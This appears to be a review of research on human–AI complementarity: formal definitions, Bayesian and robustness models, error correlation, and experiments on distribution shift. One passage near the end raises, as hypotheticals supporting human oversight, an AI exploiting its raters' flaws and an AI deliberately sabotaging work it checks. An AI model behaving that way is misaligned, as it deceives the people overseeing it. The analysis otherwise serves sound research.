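# Whether human–AI complementarity lasts when the data, the AI and the people change

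## What human–AI complementarity is and what can change around it

Human–AI complementarity occurs when a human and an AI system, deciding together, make smaller errors than the better of the two would make alone. It matters wherever an organisation has a person and a machine that can both make the same decision well, such as reading an X-ray or pricing a house. Complementarity is possible because people and machine-learning models tend to err on different cases. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace this difference to two sources. One member may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient but the model has only the scan. The two may also process the same information differently. A model can pick up small variations across a vast number of images, while a person can learn a new task after a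 few attempts.

Researchers have mostly measured the resulting advantage once, on a fixed set of cases, with a fixed AI and people who had just started using it. A hospital that adopts such a system may use it for years. In that time, its patients change, the supplier replaces the model, and the staff learn or forget things about the AI and their own job. An advantage found in the original test may not last through these changes.

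### The definition

Take a dataset of cases, each made up of the information available about the case and the true answer. A loss function assigns a penalty to every answer. For a yes-or-no question the penalty might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for a house price it might be the distance from the price actually paid. Averaging the penalties over the dataset gives one loss for the human alone, one for the AI alone and one for the team. Complementarity holds on that dataset when

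L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

The inequality is strict, so a team that only equals its better member does not qualify. Subtracting the left side from the right gives the complementarity gap:

gap = min{ L(human), L(AI) } − L(team).

If the measure is accuracy instead of error, the gap is the team's accuracy minus the better member's accuracy, and complementarity holds when this gap is positive. Complementarity is also called "synergy" or "complementary team performance".

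Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the definition with 25 invented cases. The AI alone gets 13 wrong, the human alone 15 and the team 9, so the team makes 4 fewer errors than the AI. This difference is the net result of 6 gains and 2 losses. In 3 cases the AI is wrong and the team adopts the human's right answer, and in 3 more the team works out a right answer that neither had reached alone. In the 2 losses, the AI is right but the team goes wrong.

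A positive gap doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it only compares the team with the person and the AI working alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve a positive gap by performing badly together but better than either does alone. If the AI never errs, no team can achieve one.

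### Augmentation and appropriate reliance

Complementarity is easy to confuse with augmentation, which means that the human does better with the AI than without it, even if the AI alone would do better still. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define the difference precisely. A team shows augmentation if its final decisions are right more often than the human's alone, and complementarity if they are also right more often than the AI's alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found augmentation on average but no complementarity.

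Some trials produce results that are useful to a health service without testing for complementarity. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) discusses the MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, which compared an AI-supported workflow with the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported workflow cut the screen-reading workload by 44.3% at a similar rate of cancer detection. To establish complementarity, the investigators would also have had to evaluate the AI and the human reader separately under comparable conditions.

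Reliance is following the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling good advice from bad in individual cases and acting on the difference. A high rate of agreement with an accurate AI does not show appropriate reliance, because a person who accepts all its advice will also score well.

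Counting cases shows how complementarity relates to reliance. Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the human's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. It follows from their conditions that a team beats the AI exactly when the AI errors it corrects outnumber the correct AI answers it overturns. For the team to beat the human too, the same must hold for the human's first judgments. A team can therefore show complementarity while relying badly on the AI in many cases, as long as both conditions hold. But if the human is never right where the AI is wrong, even a person who relied on the AI perfectly would only match it.

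### One dataset, one AI, one state of the person

Each term in the definition is specific to the time of measurement. The losses are averages over one set of cases. The AI's loss is that of one version of one model, and the human's loss reflects what a particular person or group could do at the time. A positive gap in March is therefore evidence about April only under assumptions about what stayed the same.

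Applying the definition also requires the true answers, which usually arrive after the decision, if at all. Ferrario and colleagues remark that if the answers were available earlier, nobody would need the AI's prediction. Tracking complementarity also takes more work than tracking an AI's accuracy, because someone has to record what the human would have decided alone, what the AI advised and what the team chose.

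Ferrario and colleagues identify a theoretical challenge for complementarity: current formulations don't specify how well the advantage must hold up when the data shift or people change how they reach their judgments, or under what conditions we can expect it to persist. They propose treating past complementarity as evidence that the human–AI process is reliable. Accounts of complementarity generally seem to omit the question of persistence. Hemmer and colleagues, for example, list five limitations of their account, including the laboratory setting and the restriction to one human and one AI, but none concerns change over time.

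Experiments have done little to fill the gap in the theory. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session (median 30 trials) with no practice, and participants weren't told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 gave this feedback in any condition, and 3 of those 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 50 works chosen with adaptation in mind, yet 23 of them used one-off designs in which neither the human nor the AI adapts.

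Heydari makes time explicit by defining the gap as the team's performance at time t minus that of the better member at time t. He lets each of these quantities depend on a state that earlier interaction has helped to produce. The time index does not predict anything by itself, but with it, anyone who claims lasting complementarity has to state which parts of the situation they assume to be constant.

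### A two-region illustration

Suppose that 80% of the cases in some job are routine and 20% are unusual. An AI is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones, while a human is right on 80% of each. The AI alone scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%, and the human alone scores 80%. A team that takes the AI's answer on routine cases and the human's on unusual ones scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. The complementarity gap is 92 − 88 = 4 percentage points.

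Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes a stricter standard, which compares the team with an imaginary chooser who takes the better of the two answers on every case. A team that only selects between its members' answers, as this one does, can at best tie with that chooser, so it would not count as complementary by this standard. If the human and the AI err independently within each kind of case, both are wrong on 1% of routine cases and 8% of unusual ones, so the chooser would score 97.6%. The team's 92% exceeds the 88% it must beat under the ordinary definition but is well below 97.6%. Ferrario suggests that the stricter standard may suit high-stakes settings, but most of the literature uses the ordinary definition, which is enough for asking whether an advantage lasts.

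Four things can change around such a team: the cases, the AI, the person's beliefs about the AI, and the person's skill. In the table, only one changes at a time. The team follows its rule of using the AI on routine cases and the human on unusual ones in every row except the one where the person's beliefs change.

| What changes | AI alone | Human alone | Team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 88% | 80% | 92% | +4 |
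| Cases: half are now unusual | 77.5% | 80% | 87.5% | +7.5 |
| Cases: new right answers cut the AI to 75% on routine cases | 72% | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| AI: an update lifts it to 85% on unusual cases | 93% | 80% | 92% | −1 |
| Beliefs: the person now follows the AI everywhere | 88% | 80% | 88% | 0 |
| Skill: the human drops to 70% on both kinds | 88% | 70% | 90% | +2 |

**The cases.** Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested an AI and the cases it now handles. One of its two forms is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the right answer for each case does not. For example, an office might use an AI to advise on applications for a state benefit, where applicants with irregular incomes are the unusual cases. If a large factory closes and many of its former workers turn to freelance jobs, irregular incomes become more common, but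 any given application still deserves the same answer as before. Covariate shift can widen the complementarity gap even as the team's decisions get worse. If the 80/20 split in the illustration becomes 50/50, the team's accuracy falls by 4.5 points, but the gap nearly doubles because the AI alone loses more accuracy than the team does.

Now suppose that parliament raises the income limit for the benefit, so that the office must grant in April an application it rightly refused in March. This is concept shift, a change in the right answer for a given case. It changes the AI's accuracy within each kind of case because the AI learned from decisions made under the old limit. If the staff have read the new rules and stay at 80%, a team that keeps using the AI for routine cases ends up 4 points below the human alone. If the staff had missed the new rules too, their accuracy would also have dropped.

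**The AI.** When a supplier replaces the model, the numbers 95 and 60 can both change. The update in the table improves the AI and ends complementarity. The AI alone now scores 93%, and the human's decisions on unusual cases, which used to give the team its advantage, lower the team's score by a point. In a theoretical model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), leaving the human out also gives better results than any assisted decision once the AI passes a certain level of capability. An organisation might welcome that outcome, but it would have to notice that the AI had reached that level.

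**The person's beliefs.** A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about what the AI can do, above all about when it errs. The line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. The team in the illustration depends on the person knowing roughly where that boundary is and which side a new case falls on. A change in the person's beliefs affects who decides which cases, but leaves both solo scores unchanged. If the person comes to trust the AI on every case, the team's score falls to the AI's own 88%. If the person sees an embarrassing mistake and stops listening to the AI, the score falls to 80%, a gap of −8. If the person recognises only half of the unusual cases as unusual and lets the AI decide the rest, the team scores 90%.

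**The person's skill.** People improve with practice and get worse without it, which raises or lowers the human's 80%. In the *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) experiments, raters checking factual claims without help went from 75.1% accuracy in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. The third-wave raters came from the same pool and were more practised by then. The form of AI assistance that had worked best earlier no longer gave a statistically significant benefit.

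Decline is harder to spot because it can look like success. In the last row of the table, the human's unaided accuracy has fallen by 10 points, while the team's advantage over the human alone, its augmentation, has grown from 12 points to 20. A manager who tracks only augmentation would conclude that the system is working better than ever. Yet the team makes more mistakes than it used to, and the complementarity gap has halved. Heydari warns of the same problem with an example in which the advantage over the human rises from 10 points to 15 while the complementarity gap stays at 10 and the team's score falls from 90 to 85. Catching the decline requires an unaided baseline, a measurement of how well people do the task without the AI, taken again whenever someone wants to claim that the team is still worth having.

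## When complementarity is possible, and how robust the conditions are

In experiments, teams of a human and an AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports the pooled result as −0.23, which means the average team scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below its better member.

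According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, the meta-analysis found complementarity more likely when the human outperformed the AI, and when the AI did only part of the task. People found it harder to add anything when the AI was stronger. This suggests that complementarity may not last, because the AI may overtake the human after a few updates. But the meta-analysis compared different experiments and didn't follow any one team as its AI improved. The experiments also date from mid-2023 or earlier, before most of today's language models existed.

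An average like this measures only how well people used the advice they got, so we need theory to work out how well they could have used it.

### Conditions when the parameters are known

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of two sources that are each nearly useless for deciding on treatment but very useful together. One patient in a thousand has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because so few patients have the disease that false alarms far outnumber correct flags. If the doctor and the AI err independently, flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

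Now suppose the AI relies on exactly the same evidence as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. The doctor and the AI are each as accurate as before, but the team has lost its whole advantage because their error correlation has increased. Error correlation is the extent to which the two err on the same cases and in the same direction.

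In *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that combines a person's confidence with an AI's, and used it to work out when such a pair beats a group of people or a group of AIs. The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's must be low, although Guo and colleagues point out that this is not sufficient.

The team must also have some way of telling whom to follow. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) model the team's loss as a weighted average of the human's and the AI's, where both losses can differ from one region of cases to another. Because an average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, the team can at best match the better member within any one region. If the AI is better in every region, the team can't beat it overall. Complementarity requires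 the human to be better in some regions and the AI in others, and the team must give each more weight where it is better. With the same weights everywhere, the team's overall loss would be an average of the two overall losses.

In the two-region illustration, the update to the AI ended complementarity because it left no region where the human was better.

For numerical estimates, the averaging assumption is too strict. If one valuer prices a house £10,000 too high and another £10,000 too low, the average of their prices is exactly right, even though the average of their losses is not zero. A team can therefore beat both its members on a single case if they err in opposite directions.

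Guo and colleagues argue that when the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. When two equally accurate members answer yes-or-no questions so hard that both are close to guessing, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. With K possible answers, it is smaller by a factor of √(K − 1). They tested the claim on what they describe as 4,000 person–AI pairings in an image-recognition task with 16 categories. Below the threshold, the combined answers beat the better member by 4.2 percentage points on average. Above it, the advantage was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

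There are reasons to doubt the impossibility claim. The published proofs are sketches. Guo and colleagues write that more accurate members need a lower error correlation, but the threshold in their formula rises with accuracy. The 145 participants and 20 models in the image task can form only 2,900 pairs, not 4,000. Most importantly, the claim fails in a simple textbook example. If both members get equally good readings of each case, with normally distributed noise whose correlation is r, then averaging the readings multiplies sensitivity (how well they separate the two possible answers) by √(2/(1 + r)), which is above 1 for every r below 1. A high correlation therefore makes the possible gain small but doesn't rule it out, and the image data are compatible with this weaker conclusion.

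Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) reached a negative result that does not depend on how high the correlation is. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* summarises it, someone who lacks data on how the human's and the AI's predictions jointly relate to the truth cannot combine them into something better than each member's calibrated predictions, except under restrictive conditions. This matters for any team whose circumstances change, because the change makes those data out of date.

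### What the person must be able to assume about the AI

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what someone must assume about an AI to be sure of benefiting from it. One of their examples is a scientist choosing which experiments to run. The scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments, but has to run them to learn how good the forecasts are.

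Let θ be the true quantity, such as the size of an experimental effect. The human and the AI each have a signal, which is a scaled and noisy reading of θ:

φH = λH·θ + εH

φAI = λAI·θ + εAI

All these quantities average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, and the errors εH and εAI may be correlated. The variances and covariances then describe the situation completely. (A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.)

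Byun and Wilder give the person an uncertainty set, which contains every situation the person considers possible. Only Cov(φAI, θ), which measures how closely the AI's signal follows the truth, varies within this set. The person knows how good their own judgment is, and they know how closely the AI's signal follows their own signal because they can compare the two without waiting for any results.

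Byun and Wilder scale the human's signal so that, without an AI, the best forecast is simply φH. The team's forecast is φH + b·φAI, where b is the weight on the AI. They prove that the person loses nothing by considering only linear rules, since for any other rule there is a linear one that does at least as well in every situation in the set. Expanding the squares gives the effect of using the AI on expected squared error:

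L(team) − L(human) = b²·Var(φAI) − 2b·Cov(θ − φH, φAI).

The first term is the cost of bringing in another noisy signal. The second is the benefit, which depends on whether the AI's signal tends to be high where the human's forecast is too low. The covariance in that second term splits into two parts:

Cov(θ − φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI)·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI|θ).

Var(φH|θ) is the variance left in the human's signal once θ is fixed, so the fraction is the share of the human's signal that is noise. The last term is the shared error, which is the covariance left between the two signals once θ is fixed.

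Now take the worst case. Let δ be the smallest value of Cov(θ, φAI) that the person considers possible, and γ the largest shared-error covariance. The covariance above is then at least

κ = δ·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − γ.

If κ is positive, the weight b = κ/Var(φAI) lowers the expected error by at least κ²/Var(φAI) in every situation in the set. If κ is zero or negative, then for every positive weight there is some situation in the set where the team does worse than the human. A guaranteed gain from a positive weight therefore exists if and only if

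γ < δ·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH).

When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is at most zero, and the person can be sure of gaining as long as they believe that the AI's output follows the truth at least a little. When the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of gaining only if the AI is better or their own judgment is noisier.

For example, let the truth have a variance of 1, the human's signal a variance of 0.5 (of which 0.25 is noise) and the AI's signal a variance of 1. The human alone has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If δ is 0.4 and γ is 0.1, then κ = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the safe weight is 0.1 and the guaranteed gain is 0.01. The expected squared error is then at most 0.49.

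Put more simply, the condition requires the person to be sure that the AI's signal covaries more with the truth than with the person's own signal. In this example, the covariance between the human's signal and the AI's is 0.3, and a little algebra shows that κ is positive exactly when δ exceeds 0.3.

If they knew the AI's true covariance with θ, the AI's signal would help them at any value other than 0.3. Above 0.3, they would add some of it to their own signal. Below 0.3, they would subtract some, because the AI would then be more useful as an indicator of their own mistakes. So without uncertainty, any AI signal that isn't redundant is useful. But someone who thinks the covariance could be above or below 0.3 doesn't know whether to add or subtract.

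The guarantee also holds only while its assumption does. Suppose the person settles on the weight of 0.1 and then uses the AI in a new field, where the AI's covariance with the truth is 0.25 and everything else is unchanged. The previously safe weight now raises the error from 0.50 to 0.52.

Byun and Wilder compare the team with the human alone, so the gain they guarantee is augmentation, which sometimes comes with complementarity. At a covariance of 0.4, the team's error is 0.49, while the best forecast from the AI's signal alone would have an error of 0.84. But if the true covariance were 0.9, the best forecast from the AI's signal alone would have an error of 0.19, while the cautious person who still gives it a weight of 0.1 would have an error of 0.39. The AI would have improved that person's forecast, but theעם result would still be much worse than the AI could achieve alone.

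The result doesn't depend heavily on the details of the setting. Byun and Wilder prove a similar one for yes-or-no investment decisions, where the person overrules their own judgment only if doing so is right under the most pessimistic reading of the AI's signal. For squared error, they also prove a guaranteed gain without assuming normal distributions, as long as both signals rise with the truth and the AI's error doesn't tend to rise with the human's.

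### Shared errors in forecasting data

To find out whether real forecasts satisfy the condition, Byun and Wilder compared human and AI errors on two datasets. They used 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 43 survey experiments from TESS (Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences), whose effect sizes people had forecast. The AI forecasts came from two OpenAI models that have since been superseded, GPT-5 on ForecastBench and GPT-5-mini on TESS. Human and AI errors were positively correlated on both datasets, which is the difficult case, with a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on TESS.

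The error correlation of 0.963 should be interpreted cautiously. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a mean squared error of 0.25. The human forecasts did worse than that, with an error of 0.514, and so did GPT-5's, with 0.451. Either the forecasts were systematically and badly wrong, or something went wrong in matching them to the outcomes. Such a high correlation also doesn't require shared reasoning. The error on each question is the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two people whose forecasts were unrelated but all close to 50% would also have almost perfectly correlated errors.

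Byun and Wilder then tried to lower the correlation by changing the instructions to the model. In different prompts, they asked it to predict the human error and correct for it, to reason differently from the human forecasters or from its own first attempt, or to ignore the background information. The correlation turned negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, when they told GPT-5-mini to give an unreasonable forecast on TESS, opposite to what forecasters typically say.

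This contrarian prompt moved the correlation on TESS from 0.216 to −0.338 and raised the error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, yet it produced the best human–AI team. The calibrated human forecasts had an error of 0.00524. Combining them with the ordinary AI forecasts reduced this to 0.00510, and combining them with the contrarian ones reduced it to 0.00490. That is only a 6.5% improvement on the human forecasts, but an organisation that chose between the two versions of the AI on accuracy would have picked the one that improved the combined forecasts less.

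Byun and Wilder tested whether the relation between human and AI errors learned on some topics can be reused on another. For each topic, they fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on all the other topics. For comparison, they also fitted weights on half of that topic's own cases, then tested both sets of weights on the other half. The table gives the mean squared errors, in thousandths for TESS. The last column shows how much the relation between the two forecasts, Cov(φH, φAI)/Var(φAI), differed between each topic and the others.

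| Topic | Weights from other topics | Weights from same topic | Difference in error | Shift in human–AI relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ForecastBench** | | | | |
| Data, series | 0.152 | 0.182 | −0.031 | −0.021 |
| Price, close | 0.178 | 0.343 | −0.165 | −0.948 |
| Violence, events | 0.121 | 0.111 | +0.010 | +0.126 |
| Market, prediction | 0.170 | 0.137 | +0.032 | −0.110 |
| **TESS (thousandths)** | | | | |
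| Agenda setting | 4.13 | 4.12 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| Framing | 12.26 | 12.01 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 | −0.37 | +0.43 |
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 | +2.47 | +0.34 |
| International rights | 3.65 | 2.66 | +0.99 | −0.21 |
| Partisanship, polarisation | 0.83 | 0.53 | +0.30 | −0.36 |
| Race, ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 | +2.23 | +0.40 |
| Representation | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.14 | +0.77 |
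| Sexual misconduct credibility | 20.46 | 13.28 | +7.18 | +0.28 |
| Transgender rights | 1.00 | 1.04 | −0.05 | +0.21 |

Borrowed weights did worse on 9 of the 14 topics, often by very little. Error increased most on the credibility of sexual-misconduct claims, but the results there varied widely across random splits of the data. The increases on immigration and race are clearer, with errors more than six times as large as with the topic's own weights. Borrowed weights did better on the price questions, which may be only because they came from more data.

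The last column can be computed without knowing any true answers, but it is a poor early warning of such failures. The relation between human and AI forecasts shifted more on representation than on any other TESS topic, yet the borrowed weights did no harm there. They did a lot of harm on immigration, where the shift was less than half as large. A team therefore seems to need some true answers from the new topic, because it can't rely on changes in how it agrees and disagrees with its AI. The test compares two ways of weighting the forecasts, not the team with its better member, so it doesn't show that complementarity disappeared on any topic.

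### Whether better AI must end complementarity

AI systems keep improving, and the complementarity gap is likely to shrink as they do. A team's loss can't fall below zero, so the gap can't be larger than the AI's own loss. If an AI errs on 2% of cases, a human can add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a stronger argument, in which the gap disappears while the AI is still far from perfect. The argument depends on correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In the earlier example, a doctor with this habit would believe that two flags meant an 83.1% chance of disease when the AI had only repeated the doctor's own evidence and the true chance was 6.5%. Enke and Zimmermann found this habit in experiments where people combined information from several sources.

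In the model, the world contains many small pieces of evidence about the truth. The human has seen some and the AI has seen some. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The quality of each member's signal is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its noise. Write τ0 for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH for the human's and τA for the AI's, and let T be the sum of the three. If the human treats the AI's signal as independent, the team's expected squared error is

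L(team) = 1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is the error the team would have if the signals really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The human alone has an error of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(τ0 + τA).

As the AI's precision grows, its own error always falls. The team's error also falls eventually, but it rises at first if the overlap is above one half. If there is any overlap, the AI's own error eventually drops below the team's, because the human counts the shared evidence twice. The table applies the formulas with τ0 and τH set to 1 and shows the range of AI precision over which each option has the smallest error.

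| Overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.45, the team is best from the start until the AI is about one and a half times as precise as the human. At 0.67, a weak AI makes the human worse, so complementarity appears only at intermediate levels of AI precision. At 0.85, it never appears, and the best arrangement switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes more precise than the human. With these settings, complementarity is impossible when the overlap exceeds 0.75.

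In the model, a better AI doesn't reduce the overlap as long as it draws its evidence at random from a fixed pool. If the human already knows 60% of what is in the pool, they will also know about 60% of whatever the AI adds. The overlap changes only if the pool changes, for instance because the AI gets a new kind of sensor, or if people begin to look at different evidence.

The conclusion that the AI eventually does better alone assumes that the human never learns to use it better. In the same paper's model, a person who combined the signals optimally would always add something, as long as they had some evidence that the AI lacked. The AI overtakes the team because people double count the evidence they share with it, so training or a better interface could postpone that point. Developers could also help by training the AI to predict what people miss. The conclusion also depends on the AI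 and the human sharing some evidence. If their evidence is entirely separate, the human is right to treat the AI's signal as independent, and the team does better than the AI alone however good the AI becomes. With an overlap of 0.1, the AI would have to be nearly six times as precise as the human before it did better alone, and in some jobs it may not have access to enough evidence to become that precise.

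This reply is weaker than it looks, because combining signals optimally requires knowing how they relate to each other and to the truth. The person in Byun and Wilder's model has no bias and still can't safely use an AI whose relation to the truth is too uncertain. Learning to use one AI well will therefore preserve complementarity only if what people learn remains true of the next version, or if they can relearn quickly enough.

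Other replies concern what the human contributes. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that people will remain necessary for overseeing AI systems, even those that judge better than people do overall. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI that is better on average may still do worse on certain problems, and its confidence can help identify those problems. In the paper's fact-checking data, people beat a stronger AI on the cases where it was least confident. This reply relies on Donahue and colleagues' condition and bears most directly on complementarity. It doesn't show that complementarity will last, because developers may remove the AI's weaknesses, and any that remain may be harder to find. If an AI system in training has learned to exploit the flaws of whoever rates it, a human and an AI rating it together may also be harder to deceive than either alone, because they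 have different weaknesses.

The researchers also argue that human values keep changing and that people are by definition the more accurate judges of what people prefer. People do have information about what they want that no AI can fully replace, but judging what someone wants is only part of most jobs. For example, a patient knows best how much pain they would accept for a longer life, but that knowledge doesn't help determine whether a shadow in a scan is a tumour.

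Their remaining reason is trust. A capable AI might deliberately sabotage the work it was supposed to check, and people have much more experience of guarding against one another than against AI systems. This may well justify keeping a person involved, but for safety rather than accuracy. A person who catches one act of sabotage in ten years could be worth employing even if their everyday corrections made the team slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which would make the complementarity gap negative on any ordinary set of test cases.

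## What happens when the cases change

A better AI leaves the human less to correct, but a change in the cases can have the opposite effect. An AI learns from past cases and is often less accurate on kinds of case that weren't among them. If people's accuracy falls less than the AI's, they have more to add, and complementarity should become easier to achieve.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, criticised how earlier experiments tested human–AI teams. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test the teams on the other. The test cases are then similar to the training cases, which leaves people little to contribute. In practice, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out, people often get AI advice on cases from unknown distributions.

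The two-region illustration followed this pattern. Its complementarity gap grew from 4 points to 7.5 when unusual cases rose from a fifth of the total to a half. This result requires the AI to be weak on unusual cases, the human to do better on them, and the human to recognise them on sight. The last requirement is easy to overlook because the illustration builds it into the team's rule.

### Testing teams on unfamiliar cases

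Liu and colleagues ran experiments on three prediction tasks, each named after its dataset. In ICPSR (40,551 defendants), participants predicted whether someone released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In COMPAS (7,214 defendants), they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In BIOS (205,360 online biographies), they read a biography and guessed whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

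To create out-of-distribution cases, the researchers kept part of each dataset out of the AI's training. They trained the ICPSR model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the COMPAS model only on defendants aged 26 or over, and the BIOS model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out-of-distribution. All three models were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature or word.

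The researchers also tried splitting the ICPSR defendants by gender, but dropped this split because the AI's accuracy differed by only 1% between the two groups. For the splits they used, they chose the cut-offs that most reduced the AI's accuracy. They then drew five random samples of test cases and kept the one with the largest drop. The experiment therefore shows how teams perform when a shift has hurt the AI, but gives little evidence of how often or how badly shifts hurt it.

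Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, 216 in each of six conditions. Everyone judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. One group worked without AI. The other five first studied five or six examples, each with the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. Two of these groups then judged the cases alone, while the other three saw the AI's prediction and an explanation for every case.

| Task | Cases | Human alone | AI alone | People helped by the AI, compared with the AI alone |
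|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | Worse in every condition |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | Not significantly better in any condition |
| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | Worse in every condition |
| COMPAS | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | Not significantly better in any condition |
| BIOS | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | Worse in every condition |
| BIOS | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | Worse in every condition |

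Teams came closer to the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones in nearly every condition, as the argument predicts, but they never significantly exceeded it. On the young ICPSR defendants, unaided people were slightly more accurate than the AI, so teams would have had to beat them too to show complementarity. In both tasks about defendants, no form of help significantly changed people's accuracy. On BIOS, seeing the AI's predictions made people more accurate on both short and long biographies, so those teams showed augmentation, though they remained well below the AI's accuracy.

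Liu and colleagues found that interactive explanations didn't make teams more accurate or reduce over-reliance, though they had hoped the explanations would help people catch the AI's mistakes. The ordinary explanations coloured the features or words that pushed the prediction one way or the other. The interactive ones also let participants change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In ICPSR, the group that had interactive explanations throughout accepted the most wrong predictions.

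In the two tasks about defendants, participants nevertheless found the AI's help more useful when the explanations were interactive. They were also more likely to name age and type of offence (in ICPSR) or race and sex (in COMPAS) as important to their decisions. In ICPSR, they were less likely to name the three best predictors of the outcome, which were earlier failures to appear, arrests and convictions.

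One possible reason for the failure is that these explanations don't show whether the AI was trained on similar cases. A participant can move a slider to see how the prediction changes with age, but this doesn't reveal that the AI's training data included no one under 25. Liu and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could show how similar a case is to the training data.

### How much accuracy people lose

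The experiment appears to confirm that people cope better than the AI with unfamiliar cases. From familiar to unfamiliar cases, the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 points on ICPSR, 9.4 on COMPAS and 7.5 on BIOS. The accuracy of unaided people fell by 5.0 points on ICPSR and 5.5 on COMPAS, and rose by 4.9 on BIOS.

The figures for defendants should be compared with guessing, which would score 50% because half of the test cases had each outcome. On COMPAS, people's margin over guessing fell from 10 points to 4.5, while the AI's fell from 15.5 to 6.1. Young defendants may be harder for both people and the AI to predict. A shift that moves both closer to guessing narrows the gap between them without giving people any knowledge that the AI lacks.

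A second model trained on defendants of all ages could show whether the original model struggled with young defendants because they were unfamiliar or because they were hard to predict. If unfamiliarity was the problem, the second model should do much better on them than the original, rather than about the same. The ICPSR results fit the argument somewhat better, since the AI lost nearly three quarters of its margin over guessing, while people lost less than half of theirs.

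BIOS is the best evidence that people hold up better than the AI when the cases change, because people improved on short biographies. But the AI started more than 20 points ahead and was still 8 points ahead after the shift. An AI with a large lead can lose a lot of accuracy before an average person's help becomes useful.

Crowdworkers may also be a poor guide to how professionals perform, because professionals have learned from the particular cases they see at work. For example, a benefits officer who has spent ten years on applicants with steady salaries may be as unprepared as the AI when a factory closes and freelancers start applying. Asking the applicant a question or reading up on the rules would help, but only if the officer has time.

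### Whether people notice

In both tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the AI roughly 10 percentage points less often when the defendant was young. In ICPSR, they were also less likely to agree with its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong.

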